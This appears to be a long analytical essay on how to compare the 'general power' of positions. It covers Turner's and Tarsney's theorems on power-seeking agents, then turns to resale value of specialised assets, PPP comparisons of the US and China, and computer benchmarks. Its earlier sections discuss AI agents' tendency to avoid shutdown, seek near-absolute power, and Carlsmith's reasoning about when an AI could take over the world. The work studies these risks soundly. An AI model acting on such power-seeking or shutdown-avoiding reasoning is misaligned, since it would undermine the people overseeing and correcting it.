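A different set of features can weaken the tendency. Suppose an agent can reach 1,000 final states if it survives and one if it dies. If every state has its own reward, at least 1,000 times as many permutations favour surviving as dying. If the only features are being alive and being dead, there are only two rewards to swap, so every goal that favours surviving has a counterpart that favours dying, and the ratio falls to 1:1. This is reasonable if we know only that the agent's goal depends on whether it survives, because the goal could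 go either way. It would be a poor guide to an agent that might want any of a thousand things it can do only while alive.

Features can also prevent the theorems from applying. In another of Turner's examples, rewards depend on an agent's coordinates on a grid. Going left leads to the points (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). The agent prefers to go left if both coordinates have negative weights, and right if both have positive weights. In either case, swapping the two weights doesn't change the preference, because both weights still have the same sign. Counting permutations therefore can't show whether most goals favor going left or right. That depends on how likely negative weights are compared with positive ones.

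### Goals over actions and observations

A goal can also depend on a whole history. Turner's example is an agent that sees a black-and-white image and flips one pixel at each step. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning its later actions no longer affect what it sees. If it flips the second pixel instead, it keeps control.

A small version has four pixels and three steps. After flipping the second pixel, the agent can flip any of the four pixels on each of the two remaining steps, which gives 16 possible sequences of images. These sequences end in only seven different images, because the order of the flips makes no difference and flipping the same pixel twice restores it. After dying, the agent sees the same thing whatever it does, although its remaining choices still form 16 different sequences of actions.

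| What goals can depend on | Possibilities after dying | Possibilities after surviving | Average best value after dying | Average best value after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final image and whether the agent is alive | 1 | 7 | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| The whole sequence of images | 1 | 16 | 0.500 | 0.941 |
| The whole sequence of images and actions | 16 | 16 | 0.941 | 0.941 |

The averages assume that each possibility has an independent random value between 0 and 1. Turner reaches the same ordering for longer histories. The tendency to survive is moderate for goals that depend on states, very strong for goals over sequences of observations, and absent for goals over sequences of actions and observations. If a goal can reward any sequence of actions for its own sake, then under some goals a robot does best by twitching forever, which it can do whether or not the twitching has any effect.

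This example depends on the agent continuing to choose actions after it has "died", as the locked-up student continues to whistle. If death ended its choices, dying would lead to one history and surviving to 16, and the tendency would return. The example also produces only a tie. Putting even 1 per cent of the weight on goals that depend on images alone gives surviving the higher average, because surviving does better on those goals and equally well on the rest.

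### Choosing a description

Turner's appeal to the information a system receives gives one way to choose between descriptions, because it rules out distinctions the system can't detect, like the 5 googolplex ghosts. But the system's goals may not depend on every distinction it can detect. A robot with a sharper camera can tell more states apart without caring about any of the extra differences. In the exchange with Ofer, Turner also suggested looking at the concepts an agent has learned and uses to plan. That seems closer to what matters, since an agent that thinks of all sheep-counting as one activity is unlikely to prefer one sheep to another.

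Krakovna and Kramar's version of the theorem starts from an explicit set of permitted goals, and the permutations it counts must not lead outside that set. Suppose training can only produce goals that value all of Dreamland's states alike. Swapping the reward of one sheep-counting state with that of the upper right state would usually make its reward differ from those of Dreamland's other states, so the result would not be a permitted goal. The argument that favours Dreamland then fails. Swapping the reward shared by all of Dreamland's states with the upper right state's reward still gives a permitted goal, and counting such swaps favours the right room again.

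Ofer proposed weighting goals by how likely people are to encounter an AI system that pursues them, and expected simpler goals to be more likely. A goal that assigns unrelated values to a million nearly identical states would therefore get little weight. Turner replied that some simple goals depend on records of actions, such as the goal that a log should begin with a particular action. Favoring simpler goals therefore reduces the influence of arbitrary detail but doesn't determine which features count.

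A particular agent's behaviour could provide better evidence. If the agent would accept a delay to move from one sheep-counting state to another, its goal distinguishes them, and the longest delay it would accept indicates how much the difference matters. If it wouldn't give up anything to move, an observer can treat the two states as one outcome, even if the agent's sensors can easily tell them apart. A comparison meant to cover many possible agents can't rely on this test. Whoever makes the comparison has to defend the description, like the weights, by giving reasons to think that the goals in question depend on those differences.

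## Avoiding the worst outcome or promoting the best

The weighting can decide which of two positions is more powerful even when everyone agrees on the list of outcomes and treats them all alike. Tarsney proves this with a pair of positions that give an agent different kinds of control over chance.

Suppose a group of friends will draw their holiday destination from a hat containing ten slips, each with the name of a different city. A friend who has the *veto* can remove one slip before the draw, which leaves nine cities with a chance of 1/9 each. A friend who has the *boost* can instead add two extra slips for one city. That city then has three slips out of twelve, a chance of 1/4, and every other city has a chance of 1/12. (With *n* cities, the veto leaves *n* − 1 of them with equal chances, and the boost gives one city a chance of 3/(*n* + 2) and each of the others 1/(*n* + 2).)

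Some people are easy to please and would be happy in nine of the cities and miserable in the tenth. If a happy holiday scores 1 and a miserable one 0, the veto is worth 1 to them, because it removes the bad city. The boost is worth only 11/12, because the bad city still has one of the 12 slips in the hat. Other people are hard to please and would be happy in only one city. The veto gives them a 1/9 chance of going there, and the boost gives them a 1/4 chance.

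### Majority and average

Let *w* be the weight on people who are easy to please, with the rest on people who are hard to please. Then:

- general power of the veto = *w* + (1 − *w*)/9
- general power of the boost = 11*w*/12 + (1 − *w*)/4

The veto leads by 1/12, or 3/36, among the easily pleased, and the boost leads by 1/4 − 1/9, or 5/36, among the others. The reversal threshold is therefore 5/(3 + 5), or 5/8. But the veto is better for a majority of people once *w* exceeds 1/2.

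| Weight on the easily pleased | General power of the veto | General power of the boost | Better for the majority | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.556 | 0.583 | neither | boost |
| 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.617 | veto | boost |
| 0.625 | 0.667 | 0.667 | veto | neither |
| 0.70 | 0.733 | 0.717 | veto | veto |

At 55 per cent, the two measures of power give different answers. Out of 100 people, 55 would each gain 0.083 by having the veto instead of the boost, a total of about 4.6. The other 45 would each lose 0.139, a total of 6.25. The smaller group has more at stake in total, provided that a happy holiday counts equally in both groups.

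The gap between the two thresholds depends on the number of cities. With *n* cities, the averages are equal when *w* = (2*n* − 5)/(3*n* − 6), which is 1/3 for three cities, 1/2 for four, and approaches 2/3 as *n* grows. With three cities, the disagreement is therefore reversed. If 40 per cent of people are easy to please, the boost is better for the majority, but the veto has the higher average, 0.70 against 0.68.

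### Treating every city alike

Neither position favours a particular city, and neither do the two groups of goals if every city is equally likely to be the one that people hate or the one they long for. Counting permutations can't show which position is more powerful either. In the shutdown example, swapping rewards between states turned a goal that favoured shutdown into one that favoured the right room. Here, swapping rewards between cities doesn't change which position a goal favours. An easily pleased person prefers the veto whichever of the ten cities they hate, and a hard-to-please person prefers the boost whichever one they long for.

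Whether the veto or the boost is better depends on how good a typical city is compared with the best and worst. Score each person's worst city 0 and their best 1, and let *S* be the sum of their scores for all ten. The veto is worth *S*/9, because removing the worst city leaves nine cities whose scores still add up to *S*. The boost adds two more slips worth 1 each, so it is worth (*S* + 2)/12. These are equal when *S* is 6, so a person who would be happy in exactly six cities and miserable in the other four gets 2/3 either way. The veto is better for anyone whose ten scores average more than 0.6, and the boost for anyone whose scores average less.

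Tarsney notes that one could calculate exact probabilities of choosing each option by assuming independent, uniformly distributed utilities, but leaves this for future research. For this pair, the calculation is simple. On average, the ten utilities add up to 5, the lowest is 1/11 and the highest is 10/11. The veto therefore has a general power of (5 − 1/11)/9, or about 0.545, and the boost has (5 + 20/11)/12, or about 0.568. The veto is better only when the eight utilities between the lowest and highest, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, add up to more than 5, which happens about 11 per cent of the time.

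A different distribution gives the opposite result, even if the cities' utilities are still independent and identically distributed. If each city has an 80 per cent chance of being acceptable to a given person, the veto is better for about 77 per cent of people and the boost for about 3 per cent. The rest do equally well with either.

### Four ways to rank positions

Tarsney wants to know what an observer can predict about an agent while knowing almost nothing about its goals. The agent maximises expected utility, and its goals are randomly generated from a distribution that meets three conditions. First, shuffling a set of utilities among the outcomes doesn't change the probability that the agent has those utilities. Second, every range of possible utilities, however narrow, has a nonzero probability. Third, there is no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, since it would then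 have no real goals. When two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

*Weak* convergence, as before, requires only that such an agent be at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position. *Strict* convergence requires that it be more likely to do so, and *absolute* convergence requires that it do so with probability 1. Each requirement must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

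Tarsney considers four rankings, all based on the lotteries that each position offers.

| Ranking | When one position ranks above another | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers all the other's lotteries and some more | Is more likely to choose it, but may not |
| Interiority | It offers all the other's lotteries, with room to adjust each in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
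| Permuted inclusion | It meets the test for inclusion after relabelling the other's outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | It meets the test for interiority after relabelling the other's outcomes | Is more likely to choose it, but may not |

Being allowed to remove only Oslo's slip from the draw includes having no say, because a person can decline to use the option and so loses nothing by having it. If they are easy to please, there is only a 1 in 10 chance that Oslo is the city they hate. Otherwise they are indifferent between having the option and having no say, and choose at random, so they choose the option with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/2, or 0.55. If they are hard to please, there is a 9 in 10 chance that removing Oslo helps, and the probability rises to 0.95. An observer who knows only that one position includes the other can infer that the person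 is more likely to choose the larger one, but not how much more likely.

In the stronger sense of interiority, the full veto ranks above having no say. Its holder can recreate the original draw by removing a slip at random. They can also move a little probability from any city to any other by removing the first city's slip more often and the second's less often. Anyone who isn't indifferent between all ten cities can benefit from this, so they strictly prefer the veto to having no say. The same is true of the boost. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can approximate interiority because they help with any end.

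The permuted rankings ignore which outcomes a position controls, so they can compare more pairs but give weaker predictions. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives three outcomes chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down ranks higher by permuted inclusion because its first lottery is the upper one with the chances of the first two outcomes swapped, and its second is an extra option. But anyone who prefers the first outcome to the second goes up, and anyone with the opposite preference goes down. The extra lottery only helps people who would have gone down anyway, so a random agent is equally likely to go either way.

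Permuted interiority avoids this because the extra options are useful to everyone. For example, one draw might give Oslo a 50 per cent chance, while another gives Rome 50 per cent but also lets the player move one percentage point between any two cities. In both draws, the other nine cities share the remaining 50 per cent equally. Someone who only wants to visit Oslo still picks the first draw. People are as likely to prefer Oslo to Rome as the reverse, but those who like the two almost equally pick the second draw because they can adjust it, which makes the second draw the more likely choice overall.

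None of the four rankings can compare the veto with the boost. Of the two, only the veto can reduce a city's chance to zero, and only the boost can raise it to 1/4. Relabelling the cities doesn't help, because each position offers the same control over every city.

A strong enough veto would prevent the reversal. A person who can remove five slips does better than someone with the boost if they are easy to please. If they are hard to please, they have only a 1/5 chance of getting the one city they want, compared with 1/4 under the boost. The threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.375, and with six removals it disappears. Keeping a favourite city and three others chosen at random gives the favourite a 1/4 chance and each other city 1/12, as the boost does. Keeping four of the nine acceptable cities at random gives the same chances as the original veto. The power to remove six slips therefore dominates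 both positions.

### Why a complete ranking fails

Any complete ranking of the veto and the boost, even one that ties them, gives a wrong prediction for at least one of two distributions of agents. In the first, 99 per cent of the weight is on easily pleased agents, who are equally likely to hate each city, and 1 per cent is on agents with independent, uniformly distributed utilities. A random agent then chooses the veto at least 99 per cent of the time. The second distribution replaces the easily pleased agents with hard-to-please ones, and a random agent chooses the boost at least 99 per cent of the time. Both distributions meet Tarsney's three conditions.

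Tarsney mentions a natural candidate for a complete ranking, which takes the highest probability that a position can give to each set of outcomes and averages it over all the sets. With ten cities there are 1,024 sets, and the average is 0.555 for the veto and 0.583 for the boost, so this measure ranks the boost higher. But it is the same as general power with equal weight on every set of cities that a person might find acceptable. Most of those sets contain about half of the cities, so goals that nearly any city would satisfy get little weight.

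One can still rank every pair by choosing one weighting, as Turner and colleagues do when they calculate POWER. That ranking may be very informative about agents whose goals fit the weighting. But Tarsney's proof rules out a ranking that remains predictive for every weighting that treats outcomes alike. An observer trying to predict whether an agent will choose the veto or the boost needs to know roughly how many outcomes the agent would find nearly as good as the best, but not which ones.

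### Near-absolute power

A person who can remove nine slips chooses the destination outright. Tarsney uses the term "absolute power" for the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A position with absolute power offers every lottery that any other position does, so no agent can do better elsewhere. Turner and colleagues prove a similar limit for POWER, which can't exceed the highest reward in any state, averaged over goals. An agent reaches this limit if it can move to any state in one step and stay there.

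Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive as absolute power, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in value. Someone who can give any city a 99 per cent chance, with the other 1 per cent divided equally among the remaining nine, has a better position than someone with the boost, for every goal except complete indifference. The disagreement between types of agent that made the veto and the boost hard to compare does not matter here.

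The veto is still slightly better for people who are easy to please. It is worth exactly 1 to them, while near-absolute power is worth about 0.999 because there is a small chance that the draw will send them to the city they hate. For people who are hard to please, near-absolute power is worth 0.99 and the veto only 0.11. The veto has the higher average only if more than 99.8 per cent of the weight is on the easily pleased. But if the easily pleased make up 55 per cent of people, a majority prefers the veto, though by only about a thousandth of a point. A large average advantage for near-absolute power therefore doesn't guarantee that most agents will choose it over a position that already gives them nearly everything they want.

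### Costs and existing prospects

How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it can expect without that power. If failure leads to its worst outcome, with a score of 0, an agent whose present position is worth *v* should make the attempt when its chance of success is greater than *v*.

| Agent | Present position | Value of staying | Highest risk of failure worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
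| Easy to please | Veto | 1 | 0% |
| Easy to please | Boost | 0.917 | 8.3% |
| Hard to please | Boost | 0.250 | 75% |
| Hard to please | Veto | 0.111 | 88.9% |

The risk worth taking for the same prize varies widely, so Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power is very costly. The argument predicts much less in a world with many competing agents, where even the most powerful can't hope for total control. Seeking power there is risky and may rule out things like a quiet private life. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, makes the related point that AI systems unsure of defeating humanity have less reason to choose conflict over cooperation when their chance of success is lower.

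In an essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, Carlsmith separates four considerations: how satisfied the system is with its best alternative, how much it values the power it would gain, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, and how bad failure would be. One example is an employee who could hack into the company's payment system and steal $10 million. Wanting the money doesn't make this a good idea for someone who likes their job, dislikes lying and has a 50 per cent chance of failing to hack in or getting caught later.

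Carlsmith argues that two of these considerations would matter much less if an AI system could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. The system would be unlikely to fail, and it could probably find a method that didn't conflict with its inhibitions. It would then only need to see some benefit in taking over compared with its best alternative.

Small costs can still deter an agent that is already content. An easily pleased agent with the boost gains about 0.083 from absolute power, so a cost of 0.1 would deter it even if success were certain. A hard-to-please agent with the boost would accept any cost below 0.75. Thorstad points out that most people find world domination unappealing, beyond just expecting to fail at it. If they dislike its results, such as the harm to others, Tarsney's framework can represent this in their goals by assigning those outcomes lower utility.

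An aversion to the act of seeking power is harder to include, since utilities in the framework depend only on final outcomes. Tarsney accepts that if agents can have such aversions, no goal is certain to attract every agent, but suggests that the weaker forms of convergence might still hold. If we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. This doesn't apply to an agent whose designers have successfully trained it to avoid seeking power.

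The agent also needs enough time to use the power it gains. In Carlsmith's example, a system that must finish a coding task in ten minutes might benefit in principle from hacking into more computers, but it may not have time to do so. For that system, the comparison should include only outcomes it can still affect before the deadline.

One agent can have absolute power without taking power away from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but would all go along with any other toppings that one of them suggested, so each friend has absolute power over the order. If they wanted different toppings and refused to give way, one of them could get their preferred pizza only if the others couldn't prevent it.

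## Cash or a specialised asset

A specialised asset, such as a machine for cutting aircraft wings, can be worth more than money for one purpose and far less for everything else. Suppose one person has 100 units of cash and another owns a machine that is worth 150 for its own purpose, because a new one would cost that much. Take the value of a position for a goal to be the amount of resources its owner can put towards that goal. The cash owner can put 100 towards anything, including the machine's purpose, perhaps by renting a smaller machine. The machine owner has 150 for goals that need the machine. For any other goal they have to sell it, and if it sells for a third of 150, they have 50. Let *w* be the weight on the machine's own purpose. Then:

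- general power of the cash = 100
- general power of the machine = 150*w* + 50(1 − *w*) = 50 + 100*w*

The machine gives more power only when its own purpose has more than half the weight.

For the general case, let *C* be the amount of cash, *V* the machine's value for its own purpose and *S* the price it sells for. The machine leads by *V* − *C* on its own purpose, and the cash leads by *C* − *S* on the others. The reversal threshold is therefore

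*w** = (*C* − *S*) / (*V* − *S*).

A reversal is possible only if *C* lies between *S* and *V*. If the machine sells for 100 or more, it dominates the cash, and no change of weights can make the cash more powerful. If nobody will buy the machine, *S* is zero and the threshold is 100/150, or 2/3.

### What equipment sells for

When military spending fell after the Cold War, aerospace companies closed many of their factories. In *Displaced Capital* (2001), Ramey and Shapiro followed the equipment from three such plants in southern California. The plants sold more than 20,000 lots to over 1,000 buyers for $18.7 million.

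Ramey and Shapiro knew what the company had originally paid for 127 lots from one plant. They adjusted those prices for inflation and for the estimated value the equipment had lost through age. The equipment sold for an average of 28 cents per dollar of the resulting replacement cost. The most specialised items lost the most value. A new forklift would lose about 41 per cent of its value if its owner resold it immediately, and a profiler, a machine at least 75 feet long that cuts large sections of fuselage or wing, would lose about 83 per cent.

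One of their examples shows how a specialised asset can lose value outside its industry. A company from outside the aerospace industry bought an aerospace wind tunnel and rented it out for $900 an hour to customers such as architects and bicycle helmet designers. The tunnel can produce winds of 270 miles per hour, but most of these customers need only low speeds and have no reason to pay for higher ones.

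*Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, by Kermani and Ma, covers a wider range of industries using documents from American bankruptcies. A company that keeps operating under Chapter 11 must estimate what its assets would fetch if it closed and sold them, usually over six months to a year. Specialist appraisers typically visit the sites to produce the estimates. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these analyses from 2000 to 2018, covering nearly 50 industries, and divided each estimate by the asset's book value (cost minus depreciation). In the average industry, the estimated recovery was 35 per cent of book value for property, plant and equipment, and 45 per cent for inventory.

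The next table applies the formula to some of these rates, again comparing 100 in cash with an asset worth 150 when used for its intended purpose.

| Asset | Source | Share of value recovered | Weight at which it equals cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car dealers' fixed assets | Kermani and Ma | 4% | 0.65 |
| Aerospace profilers | Ramey and Shapiro | 17% | 0.60 |
| Aerospace equipment, average | Ramey and Shapiro | 28% | 0.54 |
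| Fixed assets, average industry | Kermani and Ma | 35% | 0.49 |
| Aerospace forklifts | Ramey and Shapiro | 59% | 0.19 |
| Transport services' fixed assets | Kermani and Ma | 62% | 0.12 |
| Car dealers' inventory | Kermani and Ma | 88% | none: the asset dominates |

The same car dealer has assets at both ends of the range. Almost anybody can use the cars, while the showroom fittings suit one business in one building. As the recovery rate rises, the threshold falls slowly at first and then quickly. It falls by only 0.05 as the rate rises from 4 to 17 per cent, but from 0.19 to zero between 59 and 67 per cent.

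Companies' estimates of their own liquidation value in bankruptcy filings could be biased, since a low value helps to justify keeping the company going. Kermani and Ma checked these estimates against other evidence. Their recovery rate for machinery and equipment in aerospace manufacturing is 32 per cent, close to what Ramey and Shapiro found in actual sales. A large bank also told Kermani and Ma that lenders advance 20 to 30 per cent of the book value of such assets.

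It is less clear how typical aerospace is. An auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment rates 10 out of 10 for how easily it can be sold to other sectors, compared with 2 for steel equipment. Kermani and Ma's figures don't show such a gap. Fixed assets recover 43 per cent in the primary metal industry and 38 per cent among makers of transport equipment, which include aircraft makers.

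Kermani and Ma also found that recovery rates are lower in industries whose equipment is costly to move, made to order or quick to wear out. These three physical properties explain nearly 40 per cent of the differences in recovery rates between industries. The estimates imply that an asset with none of them would recover roughly its full book value, which would make it close to cash.

### Finding a buyer and being one

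The resale price is not a fixed property of a machine. In Ramey and Shapiro's data, other aerospace companies paid about 40 per cent more than outsiders for comparable equipment. For machine tools, that is roughly the difference between recovering 28 and 40 per cent, which would lower the threshold from 0.54 to 0.44. (Aerospace companies mostly bought through a private sale, so some of the premium may come from how the company sold the equipment. When Ramey and Shapiro separate the two effects, the premium for an aerospace buyer falls to 29 per cent.)

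Finding those buyers takes time, and an owner with cash can more easily wait. The owner of one plant had plenty of cash and spent four months selling privately before holding an auction. Aerospace companies accounted for 32 per cent of that plant's sales. The owner of another plant was heavily in debt and held only auctions, and aerospace companies accounted for 4.6 per cent of that plant's sales. Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to impatience, since the equipment seemed similar. A machine therefore adds more power to someone who already has cash than to someone who has nothing else.

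Deadlines matter for the same reason. Someone who needs the money next week may get much less than an orderly sale would bring. Ramey and Shapiro cite a case from the *Wall Street Journal* in which a profiler that had cost $5 million new sold for $2,500 at auction.

That sale also raises a problem for the original example, because a low resale price helps anyone with cash who wants such a machine. If the machine sells for 50 and the cash owner can buy one like it for 50, the cash owner can have the machine and 50 left over. Cash is then better for the machine's purpose too, so it dominates.

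The example works only because buyers pay more in total than sellers receive. Buyers at the aerospace auctions typically paid the auction company a further 10 per cent, as well as the cost of transport and installation. Suppose the machine's owner gets 50, the auction company charges the buyer 5 and moving the machine costs 30. The cash owner can buy it for 85 in total and still dominates. If moving it costs 60, the total is 115, which the cash owner can't afford, and the threshold is one half again. So a reversal can happen only if the amount of cash is between what a seller would receive and what a buyer would have to pay, and a good second-hand market brings those two amounts closer together.

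The market for used aircraft has almost no gap. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, the economist Todd Pulvino applied a similar model to 391 sales by airlines and found a discount of about 3 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those sales happened while the industry was growing, and Ramey and Shapiro expect that an aircraft sold for a use other than flying would lose a great deal of value. An airline can therefore treat an aircraft almost as cash if it is the only one that wants to leave the business, but not if every airline wants to leave.

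### Value in use

The formula requires the asset's value for its own purpose, but the rates in the table are based on replacement cost or book value, which can be quite different. If a machine would cost 150 to replace but earns its owner 200, and it sells for 52.5, the threshold is 47.5/147.5, or 0.32, instead of the 0.49 calculated from replacement cost.

Kermani and Ma's figures are a better match for companies as a whole. They divide what all of a company's assets would fetch if sold separately by its value as an operating business. The median ratio for listed companies is 33 per cent, which gives a threshold of 0.50, almost exactly as in the opening example. For companies in bankruptcy, the median is 51 per cent and the threshold is 0.32. A quarter of the bankrupt companies have ratios of 74 per cent or more. For them, no reversal is possible against cash worth two thirds of the business,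 because breaking up the company would raise more than the cash.

These ratios apply when an owner has to dismantle the company. An owner who can find a buyer for the whole business, including its staff and organisation, may recover nearly all of its value in use. The business is then much closer to cash, even though its machines are just as specialised.

Intangible assets, such as software and patents, are harder to assess. Kermani and Ma concluded that the growth of such assets, from 6 per cent of companies' book assets in 1990 to 26 per cent in 2016, had not significantly reduced what companies would fetch in liquidation. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) re-examined the data in *Intangible Asset Specificity* and dispute this. They argue that recovery rates for intangibles are high because the sale proceeds include money from assets that are not on the balance sheet. Some of the rates do look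 odd as measures of resale value. Airlines' intangibles, for example, recover 136 per cent of book value on average, so they would count as better than cash for any goal under the formula. If Payne-Mann and Sloan are right, companies that depend on intangibles have less general power, relative to cash, than these rates suggest.

### Vouchers

A voucher is a specialised asset that looks like money. Suppose a household can have either 100 in cash or a grocery voucher for 150 that it can't sell. If the household can use the voucher only for food, and would buy no food without it, the voucher is worth 150 for food and nothing for other goals, so the threshold is 2/3.

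But nearly every household buys food, whatever its other goals are. A household that already spends 150 on groceries can use the voucher for them and put the 150 it saves towards anything, so the voucher dominates 100 in cash. If the household spends only 80 on groceries, the voucher frees 80 for other goals, compared with 100 from the cash, and the threshold is 20/70, or about 0.29. If it could sell the unused 70 at half price, it would gain another 35, and the voucher would dominate again.

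The same holds for a machine that its owner would have had to buy anyway. An asset with a single use can still help with many goals if they all require that use. The owner's general power depends on how many goals do, so a specialised asset doesn't necessarily give its owner little general power.

### Who has more money

So far, 100 in cash has been worth the same for every goal. When people face different prices, even who has more money can depend on how the goals are weighted.

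Person A has 100 and pays 5 for a haircut and 20 for a phone. Person B, who lives somewhere else, has 200 and pays 20 for each. A can afford 20 haircuts or five phones, while B can afford ten of either. If their goals require haircuts and phones in a fixed proportion, they can buy the following amounts.

| Haircuts per phone | Baskets A can afford | Baskets B can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (phones only) | 5 | 10 |
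| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 |

A can afford more of any basket with more than two haircuts per phone, and B can afford more of any other basket. B has twice as much money at face value, but this makes B more powerful only for goals that need mostly phones.

A weighting measured by spending is easy to misread because it depends on whose prices are used. In the basket where A and B tie, haircuts make up a third of the cost at A's prices and two thirds at B's. Giving haircuts half the weight therefore puts A ahead if spending is measured at A's prices and B ahead if it is measured at B's.

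Travel could prevent the reversal. Phones are easy to ship, so they cost the same in both places, but a haircut requires the barber and the customer to be in the same room. If B could visit A's barber at a cost of 5 per trip, B would pay 10 per haircut in total, so B could afford 20 of them and would dominate A. Moving costs maintain the gap in haircut prices, just as they maintain the gap between a machine's buying and selling prices.

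### The United States and China

Economists face this problem when they compare two countries' output. They can convert each country's output into dollars at market exchange rates, or they can use purchasing power parity (PPP), which applies a common set of prices to both countries, so that a haircut counts for the same amount in either.

In October, the International Monetary Fund forecast 2026 output at market exchange rates of $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). By that measure, the American economy is about 50% larger than China's. China's economy is larger at purchasing power parity, at $41.2 trillion to $30.8 trillion, according to World Bank figures in DCReport's *U.S. Ranks #2 as China Pulls Ahead*.

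Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) lists GDP at market rates and at PPP from the same set of IMF forecasts, published in October 2025, so the two measures can be compared fairly. In the 2026 forecasts, the United States is ahead by $11.2 trillion at market rates, and China is ahead by $11.7 trillion at PPP. Suppose some goals require buying things at world prices and the rest require buying things at home. The United States then has more general power if the first group gets more than 11.7/(11.2 + 11.7), or about 51%, of the weight. This is a rough illustration, because no government can spend its country's entire output, and PPP averages over goods like phones and services like haircuts, so China's advantage is larger for some domestic purchases than for others.

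In *Europe, the US, and China*, the economist Jeffrey Frankel (2026) argues that the right measure depends on what the money is buying. He considers PPP clearly correct for comparing living standards, because people buy most of their food, housing and services at local prices. But if the US and China are competing to put a naval base on a Pacific island, the relevant measure is how much their dollars and yuan are worth to the islanders. He applies the same reasoning to sanctions and trade negotiations.

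Paul Krugman also prefers PPP for comparing economic power, partly because exchange rates are so unstable. Frankel replies that the PPP figures are no steadier. They rely on international price surveys conducted only every three to six years, most recently for 2021, and successive surveys have changed the estimate of China's output by 40, 21, 16 and 5 per cent, some up and some down. China's lead at PPP would disappear if its figure fell by about 27 per cent, so a 40 per cent revision could reverse the ranking without any change in the weights or in the two economies.

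Frankel's reply seems right but incomplete. Instability is a reason to distrust both numbers, but the examples of the naval base and sanctions involve persuading or pressing foreigners. A government that pays its own soldiers and buys weapons from its own factories does so at domestic prices, so PPP is the better guide for those purchases. It is still imperfect, because an army doesn't buy the same mixture of goods as the whole economy. Krugman comes close to this position in an earlier essay, *Geoeconomics, Part I* (2026), where he writes that the measures differ because they measure different things and that the choice between them depends on how power works.

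Some sources of power barely register in either measure. Krugman points out that Iran has used its ability to close the Strait of Hormuz as a weapon, although its economy is tiny compared with the American one. Its position on the strait is very useful for one purpose but not for most others, because Iran can't sell it and spend the proceeds on something else.

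## Which computer or chip is more powerful

Anyone with a stopwatch can measure how fast a computer does a given job, but that doesn't settle which of two computers is more powerful if each is faster at a different job. *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (Smith, 1988) gives an example with three computers and two programs, which Hennessy and Patterson later used in their textbook chapter *Fundamentals of Computer Design*.

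| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |

Let *w* be the share of runs that are of program 1. The average time per run is then:

- A: *w* + 1,000(1 − *w*) = 1,000 − 999*w*
- B: 10*w* + 100(1 − *w*) = 100 − 90*w*
- C: 20

Hennessy and Patterson try three weightings, and each computer is the fastest under one of them.

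| Weights on programs 1 and 2 | A | B | C | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 500.50 | 55.00 | 20.00 | C |
| 0.909 and 0.091 | 91.91 | 18.19 | 20.00 | B |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 2.00 | 10.09 | 20.00 | A |

C is the fastest when program 1's weight is below 8/9 (about 0.889), B is the fastest between 8/9 and 100/101 (about 0.990), and A is the fastest above that.

Under each of the three weightings, a different machine splits its time equally between the two programs. C does so with equal weights. B does so with the second weighting, where program 1 runs ten times for every run of program 2, and A does so with the third, where program 1 runs a thousand times for every run of program 2. Each manufacturer could therefore claim that its machine was the fastest on a balanced workload. Hennessy and Patterson warn of a similar trick when the rules of a test fix the programs but not the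 inputs. A competitor can then choose a very large input for the program its machine runs best, so that this program dominates the total.

### Seconds or work per second

The result also depends on whether we average times or speeds. In Smith's example, each program performs 100 million arithmetic operations, so A's speed is 100 million operations per second on program 1 and 0.1 million on program 2. With equal weights, A averages about 50 million operations per second, B 5.5 million and C 5 million. A looks about ten times as fast as C, although C finishes the two programs in 40 seconds and A takes 1,001.

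Smith considers the average of the speeds useless for predicting performance, because a computer spends most of its time on whatever it does slowly. That is right for an owner who has to run both programs. But general power averages over separate goals, and some owners may need only one program. If such an owner wants to do as much of that program's work as possible in a day, the average of the speeds gives the expected amount of work. By that average, A beats C once program 1 has more than about 5 per cent of the weight, compared with 98 per cent when we average times. B is never the fastest. This is the problem of a goal's scale again, since seconds and operations per second are two ways of scoring the same runs.

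One proposed solution is the geometric mean, which for two programs is the square root of the product of their times. It ranks the machines the same way whichever one is used as the standard of comparison. Here it puts C first and ties A with B. Hennessy and Patterson object that it doesn't predict running time. If program 1 runs 100 times for every run of program 2, A and B do tie, but they average 10.9 seconds per run while C takes 20. Hennessy and Patterson prefer to measure the real workload and weight each program by how often it runs. An owner who knows the workload can do this, but a comparison of general power mostly interests people who don't know what their workload will be.

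### Arithmetic or memory

The two main limits on an artificial intelligence chip are how many arithmetic operations it can perform per second and how quickly it can move data in and out of memory (its memory bandwidth). *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists both for Nvidia's H100 and H200. The usually published figures for the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, are 148 trillion operations and 4 trillion bytes per second.

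| Chip | Trillion operations per second (16-bit) | Trillion bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM | 990 | 3.35 |
| H200 SXM | 990 | 4.8 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 |

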